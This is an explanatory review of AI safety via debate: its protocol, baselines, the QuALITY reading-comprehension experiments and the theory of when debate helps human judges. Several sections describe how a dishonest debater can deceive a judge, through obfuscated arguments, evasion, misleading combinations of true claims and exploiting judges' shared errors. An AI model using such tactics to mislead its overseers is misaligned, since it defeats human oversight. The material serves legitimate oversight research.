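# Which tasks debate helps human judges with: reading comprehension compared with other tests

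## How debate works and why it was tested on reading comprehension

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure for checking the answers of a system that knows more than its supervisor. Two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the arguments and chooses one of the answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure as a way of training AI systems. Several groups have since tested it with humans and weaker language models as judges.

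Those trials have disagreed, most plainly within one research group at New York University using one set of questions about short stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges a written argument for each of two answers and found no gain in accuracy. The team then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), again found no improvement, and concluded that for such questions "debate is not a helpful format". In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues reported that debate did help judges.

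The 2022 and 2023 results can both be true. Between the two sets of experiments, the group changed how the debates ran, how much of the story the judge could see, and what they compared debate with.

### The procedure

In the game that Irving and colleagues first described, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Because one debater's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to challenge the other's weak claims.

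"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that decides the choice, not a full list of each place's merits.

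Debate was proposed as a way to train AI systems. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their outputs, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works while the raters can recognise a good output. For example, a person who could not steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether the robot landed one. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the rater may be unable to tell whether that objection, or an objection to it, is sound. In a debate, the systems keep responding to each other's objections until the judge has enough information to decide. Systems rewarded for winning should learn to give answers that survive attack, and after training they can answer without a debate. This approach depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and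 colleagues put forward as an empirical claim.

The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

Experimenters have adapted the game for testing. The main change is that they assign the sides. If debaters chose freely, both might choose the right answer, or both a wrong one; assignment guarantees that one of them defends the truth and the other does not, so the experimenter can count how often the judge can tell which. A debate in the format of Michael and colleagues runs as follows:

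1. The judge reads the question and two candidate answers, and writes down a probability for each.
2. The debaters, who have read the story, write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and each debater replies in turn. Debaters can back their claims with short extracts, which the software marks as verbatim.
4. The judge revises the probabilities and either asks for another round or ends the debate, at which point the latest probabilities become the verdict.

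The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends with 80 percent on the correct answer scores about −0.42. A judge who stops immediately scores −1 with 50 percent on each answer and about −2.3 with 80 percent on the wrong one. The rule rewards judges for reporting their doubt honestly, and the penalty for continuing discourages them from prolonging a debate until they have seen most of the story.

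Other groups use simpler formats. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) fixes the length at three rounds, has both debaters write at the same time in every round, and caps the whole transcript at 900 words. Both formats are distinct from another technique called debate, in which several copies of a model discuss a question, with no judge, until they agree on an answer or vote on one.

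### What debate has to beat

Whether debate helps judges depends on what they would have had instead. In a hypothetical experiment, judges might pick the right one of two answers 60 percent of the time on their own, 65 percent with a single adviser, 75 percent after a debate, and 90 percent after reading the source text.

Debate's 15-point lead over the 60 percent for unaided judging means that judges got something useful from the debaters, but it may not have been their arguments. A judge who cannot see the text starts out guessing, so almost any true information from it would help. When the judge can look at the text, even briefly, the debaters must add to what the judge could find alone, and reading their arguments takes time away from reading the text. In their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues showed some judges only the passage, some the passage with snippets picked out as evidence,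 and some the passage, snippets and arguments. The difference between the last two conditions isolates the effect of the arguments.

The 65 percent comes from consultancy, a comparison that Michael and colleagues introduced. A consultant argues for one assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50 percent. The consultant is allowed to write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of text per round in both setups, and the difference in debate is the opponent. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which a rater faces one persuasive system and cannot tell its true statements from its false ones.

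Beating consultancy is therefore evidence that an opponent protects the judge from a dishonest expert, but not that the judge is better off than with no expert. If consultancy had lowered judges' accuracy to 50 percent in the invented experiment, a debate that left it at 55 percent would have beaten consultancy and still done harm. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who ran all of these comparisons side by side in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. They also test open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to how people use an AI assistant, but a judge can score well by agreeing with an adviser who is usually right, so it is more informative to measure how often judges reject wrong advice.

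The 90 percent is the ceiling, the accuracy of a judge who has read the text. A debate that reached it would have given the judge, in a few hundred words, everything needed from a document many times as long. The ceiling can be below 100 percent because some questions are arguable even for careful readers. Michael and colleagues estimated theirs at about 92.5 percent from ratings that debaters gave after each debate. Comparing debate with this ceiling is possible only when the judge's disadvantage is not having read something. Kenton and colleagues could not make the comparison on their mathematics questions because those have no hidden article to give the judge.

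Khan and colleagues combine floor and ceiling in one figure, the performance gap recovered, which they take from earlier work on training strong models with weak supervisors:

performance gap recovered = (procedure − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

For the invented debate, with unaided judging as the baseline, this gives (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so debate closed half the gap between unaided judges and judges who have read the text. The figure can be compared across tasks of different difficulty, but it becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the unaided judges had scored 85 percent, one more correct answer per hundred from the judges who saw the debate would have raised the result by 0.2. The value is negative if a procedure makes judges worse.

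*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still uses these comparisons. It compares debate over a single proposed answer with consultancy and with a judge who sees the answer without any argument. Studies can disagree about whether debate works because they used different baselines, so that is worth checking first.

### The questions

The stories and questions in the New York experiments come from *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether language models could understand long documents. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 texts. Most of the texts are fiction from Project Gutenberg, largely science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens, counting punctuation marks as well as words, and none is longer than 6,000 words.

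Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten questions with four options. *L-Eval* (2023), a later collection of long-document tests, reprints a typical question: why did a character named Syme accept a mission with another named Tate? The options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he expected a reward along the way (the right answer), that he respected Tate, and that he had no plan for his life.

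Two groups of readers then checked each question. The first group, three or five people depending on the part of the dataset, read the whole text without a time limit and answered the question. They also marked whether it had a single best answer, how much of the text one needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority agreed on the answer and a majority found it answerable and unambiguous, and 88 percent of the questions passed. The second group, five people, saw the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five seconds to choose an answer. A question counted as hard if most of this group got it wrong. About half of the final questions were hard, and the writers earned bonuses for them. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers with no time limit, the majority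 answer was right on 89.1 percent of the hard questions and 97.0 percent of the easy ones.

A question counts as hard here if people cannot answer it in a hurry, but it need not take much reasoning. The untimed readers judged that only about a quarter of the hard questions needed a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* reworked 202 of the questions and found that most QuALITY questions can be answered by extracting the right paragraphs. This matters for debate because a debater can extract those paragraphs and show them to the judge.

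QuALITY questions have four answer options and a debate needs only two, so experimenters keep the right answer and choose one of the three wrong ones. Studies have made this choice differently. In their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues looked for a wrong option that at least three of the five hurried readers had picked, or that more than half of the careful readers had named as the best distractor, and dropped the question if no option qualified. Michael and colleagues took the wrong option that careful readers had most often named as the best distractor. They also used only hard questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, and left out those that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the story. Kenton and colleagues picked the wrong option at random. A random option may be one that nobody would seriously defend, so their version probably gives the dishonest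 side a weaker case.

### Ignorance that an experimenter can arrange

Oversight methods are hard to test because they are meant for questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check, and on those questions nobody can tell whether the method worked. Researchers get around this with a design called sandwiching. They find a task that some people can do and others cannot, give the oversight method to those who cannot, and see whether they then do as well as those who can. The experimenter knows the answer but hides it from the judge.

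It is hard to find people who differ in expertise, and a judge who learns from one debate is less of a novice in the next. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes reading comprehension as a common proxy because repeatable settings with a gap in expertise are hard to devise. Anyone who has read a long story is an expert on it compared with a judge who hasn't. A new story makes the same judge a novice again, and in the 2023 experiments nobody judged more than one question per story. Judges also can't rely on outside knowledge, because the stories are fiction. In 91 percent of the debates in those experiments, the judge's first estimate was between 45 and 55 percent, close to even odds.

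The stories are also too long to fit into a debate, so the debaters have to choose what to show, as an AI system would have to choose from everything it had learned in training. In the format Michael and colleagues used, debaters could reveal at most about 1.8 percent of an average story in one round. The quotations are still evidence that neither side can forge, because software can check them word for word against the story.

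Experimenters can keep the judge from knowing the whole story by limiting the time to read it, as in both 2022 studies, or by hiding the passage so that the judge sees only what the debaters quote. Either way, the judge lacks only information. Irving asked of such tests, in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Here it is knowledge of a text, but for other tasks it might be skill at reasoning. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their own work tests only a gap in information, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists other kinds of gap as things to test. A judge in a QuALITY experiment could catch up with the debaters by reading the story, but a judge facing a system that reasons better may have nothing comparable to read, and a verbatim quotation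 can't settle whether a step in the system's argument is valid.

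## What theory says a question must be like for debate to help

A verbatim quotation can settle a disagreement about what a text contains, but most disagreements are larger. Debate theory is about when two opponents can narrow a large disagreement to a point that a judge can settle just as easily.

### Narrowing a dispute to one point

Irving and colleagues picture everything that bears on a question as a tree. The proposed answer is the root, the reasons for and against it are the branches, and each reason branches further into objections and replies. The whole tree is usually too large to show to a judge. A debate, like the one about the vacation, follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path leads to the weakest point in the losing side's case. Similarly, an amateur can judge a game of Go between two professionals by counting the score at the end, without understanding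 the moves.

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example, and it works the same way on a small scale. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100. There are 25, but the judge doesn't know that, and can only add small numbers and test one number at a time. Alice must say how many of her 26 primes lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 up to 50 and 10 above 50, so she has to misstate at least one of them. If she says 15 and 11, Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide that range the same way. After at most seven divisions they disagree about a single number, perhaps whether 91 is prime, and the judge can check that it equals 7 × 13. For all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the same procedure takes about 100 rounds, although the range contains more than 10³⁰ numbers.

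To say how far such narrowing can reach, Irving and colleagues turn to complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, H, whose running time is polynomial: it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If an adviser can hand H a solution to check, H can also handle the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. A debate adds replies, and replies to replies. Alice's claim about a question *q* is then correct when

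∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can make an opening statement and then answer each of Bob's replies, whatever they are, so that H accepts her claim at the end. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question and both sides play perfectly, H can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. These include perfect play in any board game of limited length. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. It shows that a judge's weakness need not limit what debate can establish, but H, unlike a person, is a program that follows its rules without error.

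The judge needs to read only a small part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the question and the transcript that a judge has to inspect. In its main construction, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the step's two inputs. For a computation of *m* steps this comes to log₂(*m*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for essentially everything debate can decide in the PSPACE model, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input. Their figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits is the logarithm of a million, and a harder problem may take a few times as many.

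Both results give the debaters unlimited computing power. Bob always knows which half of the range or which step is false.

### A judge who sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment without language. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels of its strokes. Two players saw the whole image. The honest player argued for the true digit and the liar for another, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which chose the digit that fitted the pixels better. The players could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them.

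| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar not committed to a digit | Debate, liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain comes from making the liar commit to an answer. Without that commitment, the liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, and can change the lie to suit the pixels already revealed. Once the liar has said "8", they must defend 8 to the end. The committed version was still a hard test for the honest player, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

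The players chose their pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations and consulting the judge network on each. Human debaters cannot rehearse against their judge in this way, so the percentages are weak evidence about debates between people. The pattern of errors is more useful. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules did not allow it. Debaters who argue from quotations face a similar restriction, because no single quotation can show that something is missing from a story.

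### What the argument takes for granted

Narrowing works only if the dispute splits into parts, so that anyone who is wrong about the whole is also wrong about some part. With primes, addition guarantees this. But many real arguments rest on several pieces of weak evidence that are convincing only together. If ten clues point to a conclusion and Bob discredits one, the judge still has to decide whether the other nine are enough. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated. They also suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. They write that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they do not know whether it works in general. They also note that people often find probabilistic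 arguments hard to judge.

The judge must also be able to check the claim that remains at the end of the debate. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the debaters can never show the coin. But the judge does not always have to understand the subject. In their imagined debate over a proof thousands of pages long, Alice says that a particular lemma is the first mistake, and she can't then switch to attacking another lemma. The debate might end with the claim that a mathematical object is unique, after the debaters have agreed on statements that imply it. A judge with basic logic could see that the claim follows without knowing what the object is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they leave open whether people can really judge such steps.

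Finally, refuting a lie has to be easier than telling one. In the prime-counting debate, Alice can invent two numbers in a moment, but Bob has to know the true counts to say which of them is wrong. He could always work them out with unlimited computing power, but real debaters don't have that, and a liar can take advantage of it.

### When neither debater can find the false step

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates the researchers ran between people on physics problems, with human judges. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, exploited ambiguous words and combined true statements into a misleading whole, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each tactic. They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but neither can tell which.

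Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger than X. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere. A judge who checks individual steps will find that the honest steps are always correct and the dishonest ones almost always are.

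Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would succeed. The honest debater could explain that finding an error in the proof would be much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find one is good evidence that the proof is sound. But they also give a general method that is harder to defend against. To argue for a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems about 50 percent likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, whether or not A is true. The debater then defends each of them by the same method, which makes four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one.

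As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could do something similar for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments did not look very different. Two that they published had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument laid out, and the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities for the final claims was about 100 percent against 96 percent. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim, and they thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. Their evidence is limited because, as the discussion under the post makes clear, nobody had systematically shown the dishonest arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaw.

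They concluded that debate can be trusted with two kinds of argument, those small enough that a debater could find a single flaw and those robust enough that only many flaws together would make them fail. They also doubted that debate could convey knowledge that people gain by seeing many cases. A physicist may be right to prefer an approach because it has worked on similar problems, yet have no chain of steps to show a layperson.

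### Protocols that restrict the argument

Theorists have answered the problem by restricting the arguments a debater may use. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the debater to write out the full argument in steps a person could check. The opponent picks out a step as flawed, and the judge rules on that step alone. They prove that an honest debater with limited computing power can then win even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. One of their examples is a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A human rater would need to see only a fixed number of sentences from a contract of any length.

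The drawback is that the whole argument has to be written out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that may be impossible. An argument that is short when an AI system can judge each step may become too long to produce when every step has to be simple enough for a person to judge. A debater can avoid this problem by writing only the parts that are challenged, but can then hide an error in the parts that nobody has expanded.

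*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step-by-step expansion but changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one and say whether his probability is too high or too low. If the argument is obfuscated, Alice doesn't know where the error is any more than Bob does, so she can't reliably find a probability to correct, and Bob wins.

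This protects Bob, but it also lets him spread doubt over a sound argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the conclusion. She must also be able to find such an argument and answer the smaller questions it raises. Their example is a programmer defending a large code change. No single test proves the code correct, but good test coverage can make the case strong even if Bob has some doubt about each test. A true claim will lose if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, because an unstable true argument looks the same from outside as an obfuscated false one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the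 main theorem that came from an earlier, wrong definition of stability.

Another protocol illustrates stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which everyone has agreed to accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says 66 papers do, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of her 66 entries must then be false, so a paper that Bob picks from them at random has about a one in four chance of exposing her. She has about a 5 percent chance of escaping ten such checks. If she claims only 50 papers, one false entry is enough to reverse the majority, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The rules let Bob object that such an argument depends too much on single items, and if he is right, Alice loses.

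Li and colleagues measure this dependence with a quantity from computation theory called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. It is about 4 when two thirds of the papers support the claim. For a chain of *n* steps that must all be true, it is *n*, because a false step anywhere breaks the chain. If each smaller claim rests on still smaller ones, to a depth of *d* levels, one run of the debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ at 4 and three levels, this bound is 1 in 64, so the judge needs repeated runs. That is still far fewer than the roughly 970,000 checks needed to examine every claim when each divides into 99. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every individual question, which is a stronger guarantee than the 2025 protocol's, which holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially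 better on such an argument if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts.

These results mean that debate can use weak evidence, provided there is plenty of it and the debaters can check each piece. They still need a rule that turns the pieces into a conclusion. Li and colleagues assume that all parties agree at the start on a fairly simple rule, such as a majority vote. When the disagreement is about how much each piece should count, the debaters have no such rule to apply.

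### What the judge has to get right

The protocols also need the judge to be right about whatever question is left at the end of the debate. Random mistakes do limited damage, because using more judges or repeating questions can average them out. Mistakes that most people make in the same way are worse, because a debater who learns about them can steer each dispute towards questions that cause them.

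Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks what we would have to assume about people for debate to work despite such mistakes. He proposes assuming that human judgments are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows in advance which ones. If designers knew where the errors were, they could deal with them separately. He then handicaps Alice, who is trying to establish a claim, by letting Bob overrule the judge's answers on a set of questions that makes up no more than that fraction. With perfect play, Alice wins only if her argument would survive errors in any such set. In effect, she needs independent routes to her conclusion so that she does not depend on any one judgment.

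It is hard to say which set of questions the fraction of wrong answers should be measured over. People might be wrong about 1 percent of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters would not pick from those questions at random. They might steer most disputes toward a kind of question that almost never arises in daily life and that people usually get wrong. The verdicts would then be unreliable even though the 1 percent figure was still true. Irving notes that developers can observe which questions debaters put to judges, but they would still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

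Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. He also worried that the handicap might be too severe. If the fraction is taken over a very wide range of questions, it may include all the judgments relevant to one dispute, and Bob could overrule every one of them. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the method stopped being useful and then lower it a little, an option he admits "isn't amazing". For questions about stories, careful readers of the full text can supply the answers for comparison.

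### Two questions about stories

A short story is small by the standards of this theory. Both debaters can read all of it, and software can search it in seconds, so it is hard for a dishonest debater to hide a false statement about what it contains. Whether a debate can then settle the question depends on what the two answers disagree about.

One question in the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured a group of people. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters who are after them. The answers differ only in who will receive the passengers. Yet most of the argument for the correct answer, including all three of its snippets, supports the undisputed point that the ship wants to keep the passengers unharmed. Only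 the last sentence, "Bounty hunters are never mentioned in the story," addresses the difference between the answers.

If that sentence is false, one quotation that mentions bounty hunters would refute it. The opposing debater offers no such quotation, but says that the masters are "likely bounty hunters from context clues" and quotes a remark about rabbits in a snare to show that the ship was a trap. The dispute has now narrowed almost as far as it can. The honest debater can't prove with a quotation that bounty hunters are absent, just as the honest player in the pixel game couldn't show a blank spot. But the opponent had read the story and had every reason to quote a line about bounty hunters, so the failure to do so is strong evidence that a text of a few thousand words contains no such line. Barnes and Christiano's defence of the honest proof about RSA-2048 relies on the same reasoning,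 that when a search is easy, its failure is evidence that there is nothing to find.

A small part of the dispute still depends on interpretation, since a story could portray bounty hunters without using the words. The honest side can answer this by quoting the ship's statement, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." A judge may wonder whether the ship is telling the truth, but unlike the remark about a snare, this line directly describes what the masters want. In the experiment, nobody responded to the counter-arguments, so the exchange ended just when the honest side could have demanded the missing quotation.

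The group's single-turn study includes a question about the humbleness of a character named Si Pond. Both sides support their answers with real quotations from the story, so checking the quotations doesn't show which answer is right. Each debater can accept that the other's quotations are genuine but deny that they support the other's answer. The debate can't narrow the disagreement any further, and the judge has to decide what the quotations reveal about Pond's character. A debater can add context or quote another scene, which may well help, especially if the opponent has left out something important. But each addition gives the judge more to weigh, and the story may not contain a line that shows how much a modest remark in one scene counts against a boast in another.

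The newer protocols don't fill this gap. To use the method of Li and colleagues, the debaters would first have to agree on a rule, perhaps that a character is humble if most of the relevant scenes show it. They would then disagree about which scenes are relevant and whether one outweighs three others, which was the original dispute. A perceptive reader may be right about Si Pond because of long experience with people and fiction, the kind of knowledge that Barnes and Christiano doubted debate could convey. Judges may also share an error. If most of them take modest words at face value, the dishonest side can exploit that in story after story, and adding judges will not correct it. Later experiments on public controversies measured how much judges' existing beliefs affect their verdicts.

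Checking a point and weighing evidence differ in degree, and both story questions involve some of each. Theory gives a clear reason for debate to help when a quotation can settle the deciding point and the judge could not have found that quotation alone. Debate has less to add when the judge can search the story, because a search for "bounty" might end the alien-ship dispute without any debaters. When the dispute is about how to weigh the evidence, an opponent may still improve the judge's view of it, but none of the theorems guarantees that the honest side will win.

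For debate, reading comprehension includes more than one kind of task. *QuALITY* contains both kinds of question, and its "hard" label does not separate them, because a hurried reader can get either kind wrong. Average results therefore depend on the mix of questions, and experimenters change that mix when they choose which questions to use. Michael and colleagues, for example, left out questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two, which probably removed many of the disputes that one quotation would have settled.

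## Experiments in which judges could look at the passage

In both of their 2022 studies, Parrish and colleagues gave judges a limited time to look through the whole story. They measured separately the effects of the debaters' evidence from the story and their arguments about what it means. The evidence made judges more accurate, but neither the arguments nor a round of counter-arguments did.

### One argument for each answer

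For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 writers through the freelance site Upwork after testing 24 of 112 applicants. Each writer read a story and argued for one of two answers to each question, in at most 500 characters, with one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each. Whenever a judge picked a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong. The larger bonus compensated for the difficulty of defending a wrong answer and gave those writers a reason to be persuasive. The collection has 2,944 arguments about 112 passages, with one argument for each side of 1,472 questions.

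The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had all passed a reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, which opened the story and any help that came with it. They could click on a snippet to see it in context in the story. When the time ran out, the text disappeared and they had another 30 seconds to choose an answer. They earned a base rate of 15 cents, plus 40 cents for a correct answer.

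Three judges answered each question in each of three conditions (the passage alone, the passage with both writers' snippets, and the passage with both snippets and arguments). Judges rotated through the conditions but never saw the same question twice. About a tenth of the tasks were attention checks with an obvious answer. The median judge got 88.9 percent of these right, so careless clicking does not explain the results.

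An appendix reports accuracy separately for questions whose wrong option had tempted *QuALITY*'s hurried readers, its careful readers, or both.

| Whom the wrong option had tempted | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers (about half of the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
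| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In the top row, the snippets raised accuracy from 68.0 to 73.3 percent. This is the gain from having two writers who have read the story point judges to particular places in it, even though one of them pointed to places that seemed to support the wrong answer. Adding the arguments to the snippets, which isolates the arguments' effect, lowered accuracy slightly to 71.7 percent. The other two rows show the same pattern.

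Parrish and colleagues report no significance test for these differences. Each figure in the top row is based on roughly 2,200 judgments. If these were all independent, chance would usually shift the difference between two conditions by no more than about 2.7 points. The real margin is probably wider, because many judgments share a question or a judge. The gain from the snippets is likely to be real, but the loss from the arguments could be due to chance. The arguments are also unlikely to have helped by more than a point or two.

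The bottom row has the largest changes in both directions, with snippets adding 9.8 points and arguments taking away 4.6. The wrong answers to these questions still tempted people who had read the whole story, so more of the questions may depend on interpretation, where theory gives the least reason to expect arguments to help. But the paper does not report how many questions are in this group, and the group's figures may be less stable than the others.

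The arguments influenced judges' choices but did not make them more accurate. Compared with judges who saw only the passage, judges became about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in the argument for it. Each additional snippet raised that likelihood by 4.2 points when judges also had the arguments and by 2.8 points when they had only the snippets. Arguments for wrong answers were about as long as arguments for right ones, so preferring the longer argument could not help judges choose correctly.

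In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they used the arguments. Another 21 said they mistrusted and ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The remaining 19 gave answers that the researchers could not classify. Ignoring the arguments is sensible when the writers are wrong half of the time, but a judge who does so is relying only on the snippets. The average for that condition may therefore understate the effect of arguments on people who read them. The survey suggests that any understatement is small, because judges who used the arguments were not significantly more or less accurate than those who ignored them. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't.

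Judges may also have had too little time for the arguments. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words, which take around 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Judges with arguments finished in a median of 57 seconds, only three seconds later than judges with snippets alone. If the arguments were close to full length, many judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story. Most judges could have taken longer, since they stopped before the 90-second limit. In a pilot with a separate group of judges, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference. The little improvement they found was mainly among judges who had only the passage.

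### Adding counter-arguments

In the single-turn study, the arguments for the two answers did not respond to each other, so a misleading claim could go unchallenged. Parrish and colleagues thought this might be why the arguments misled some judges more than they helped them. For the two-turn study, they hired ten new writers (an appendix gives the number as 12) to rebut the existing arguments. Each counter-argument responded to one argument and could include new snippets. As before, the bonus was higher for writers arguing for the wrong answer.

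Parrish and colleagues also chose their judges more carefully. They recruited 32 freelancers, ran a pilot, and kept the 16 who did best after seeing the passage. In the pilot, these judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the first arguments, 56 seconds on the counter-arguments and 117 seconds once they could open the story. The researchers then limited each judgment in the main experiment to five minutes, enough for most judges to read everything and still search the text.

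A judge now answered each question twice, first with the material from the first round and again after the counter-arguments. The passage was always available, along with the arguments and snippets for some questions and only the snippets for others. There was no condition with the passage alone, because the single-turn study had already shown that snippets help.

Judges answered on a seven-position slider, with three levels of confidence in each of the two answers and abstention in the middle. Under the weaker incentive to abstain, a judge earned a 15-cent bonus for abstaining. A judge who leaned slightly towards an answer earned 30 cents if it was right and lost 5 cents if it was wrong. Someone who was 65 percent sure could therefore expect about 18 cents from leaning, which was more than the bonus for abstaining. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining,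 some because they disliked looking indecisive.

Judges were more confident than expected, so the researchers raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents and changed the payment for a slight lean to 35 cents if it was right and a loss of 17 cents if it was wrong. The same judge could now expect only about 17 cents from leaning and would do better by abstaining. The researchers intended judges to abstain unless they were at least 60 percent sure under the weaker incentive and at least 75 percent sure under the stronger one.

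| Incentive to abstain | Judgment | Help besides the passage | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct, leaving out abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | First | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Weaker | First | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
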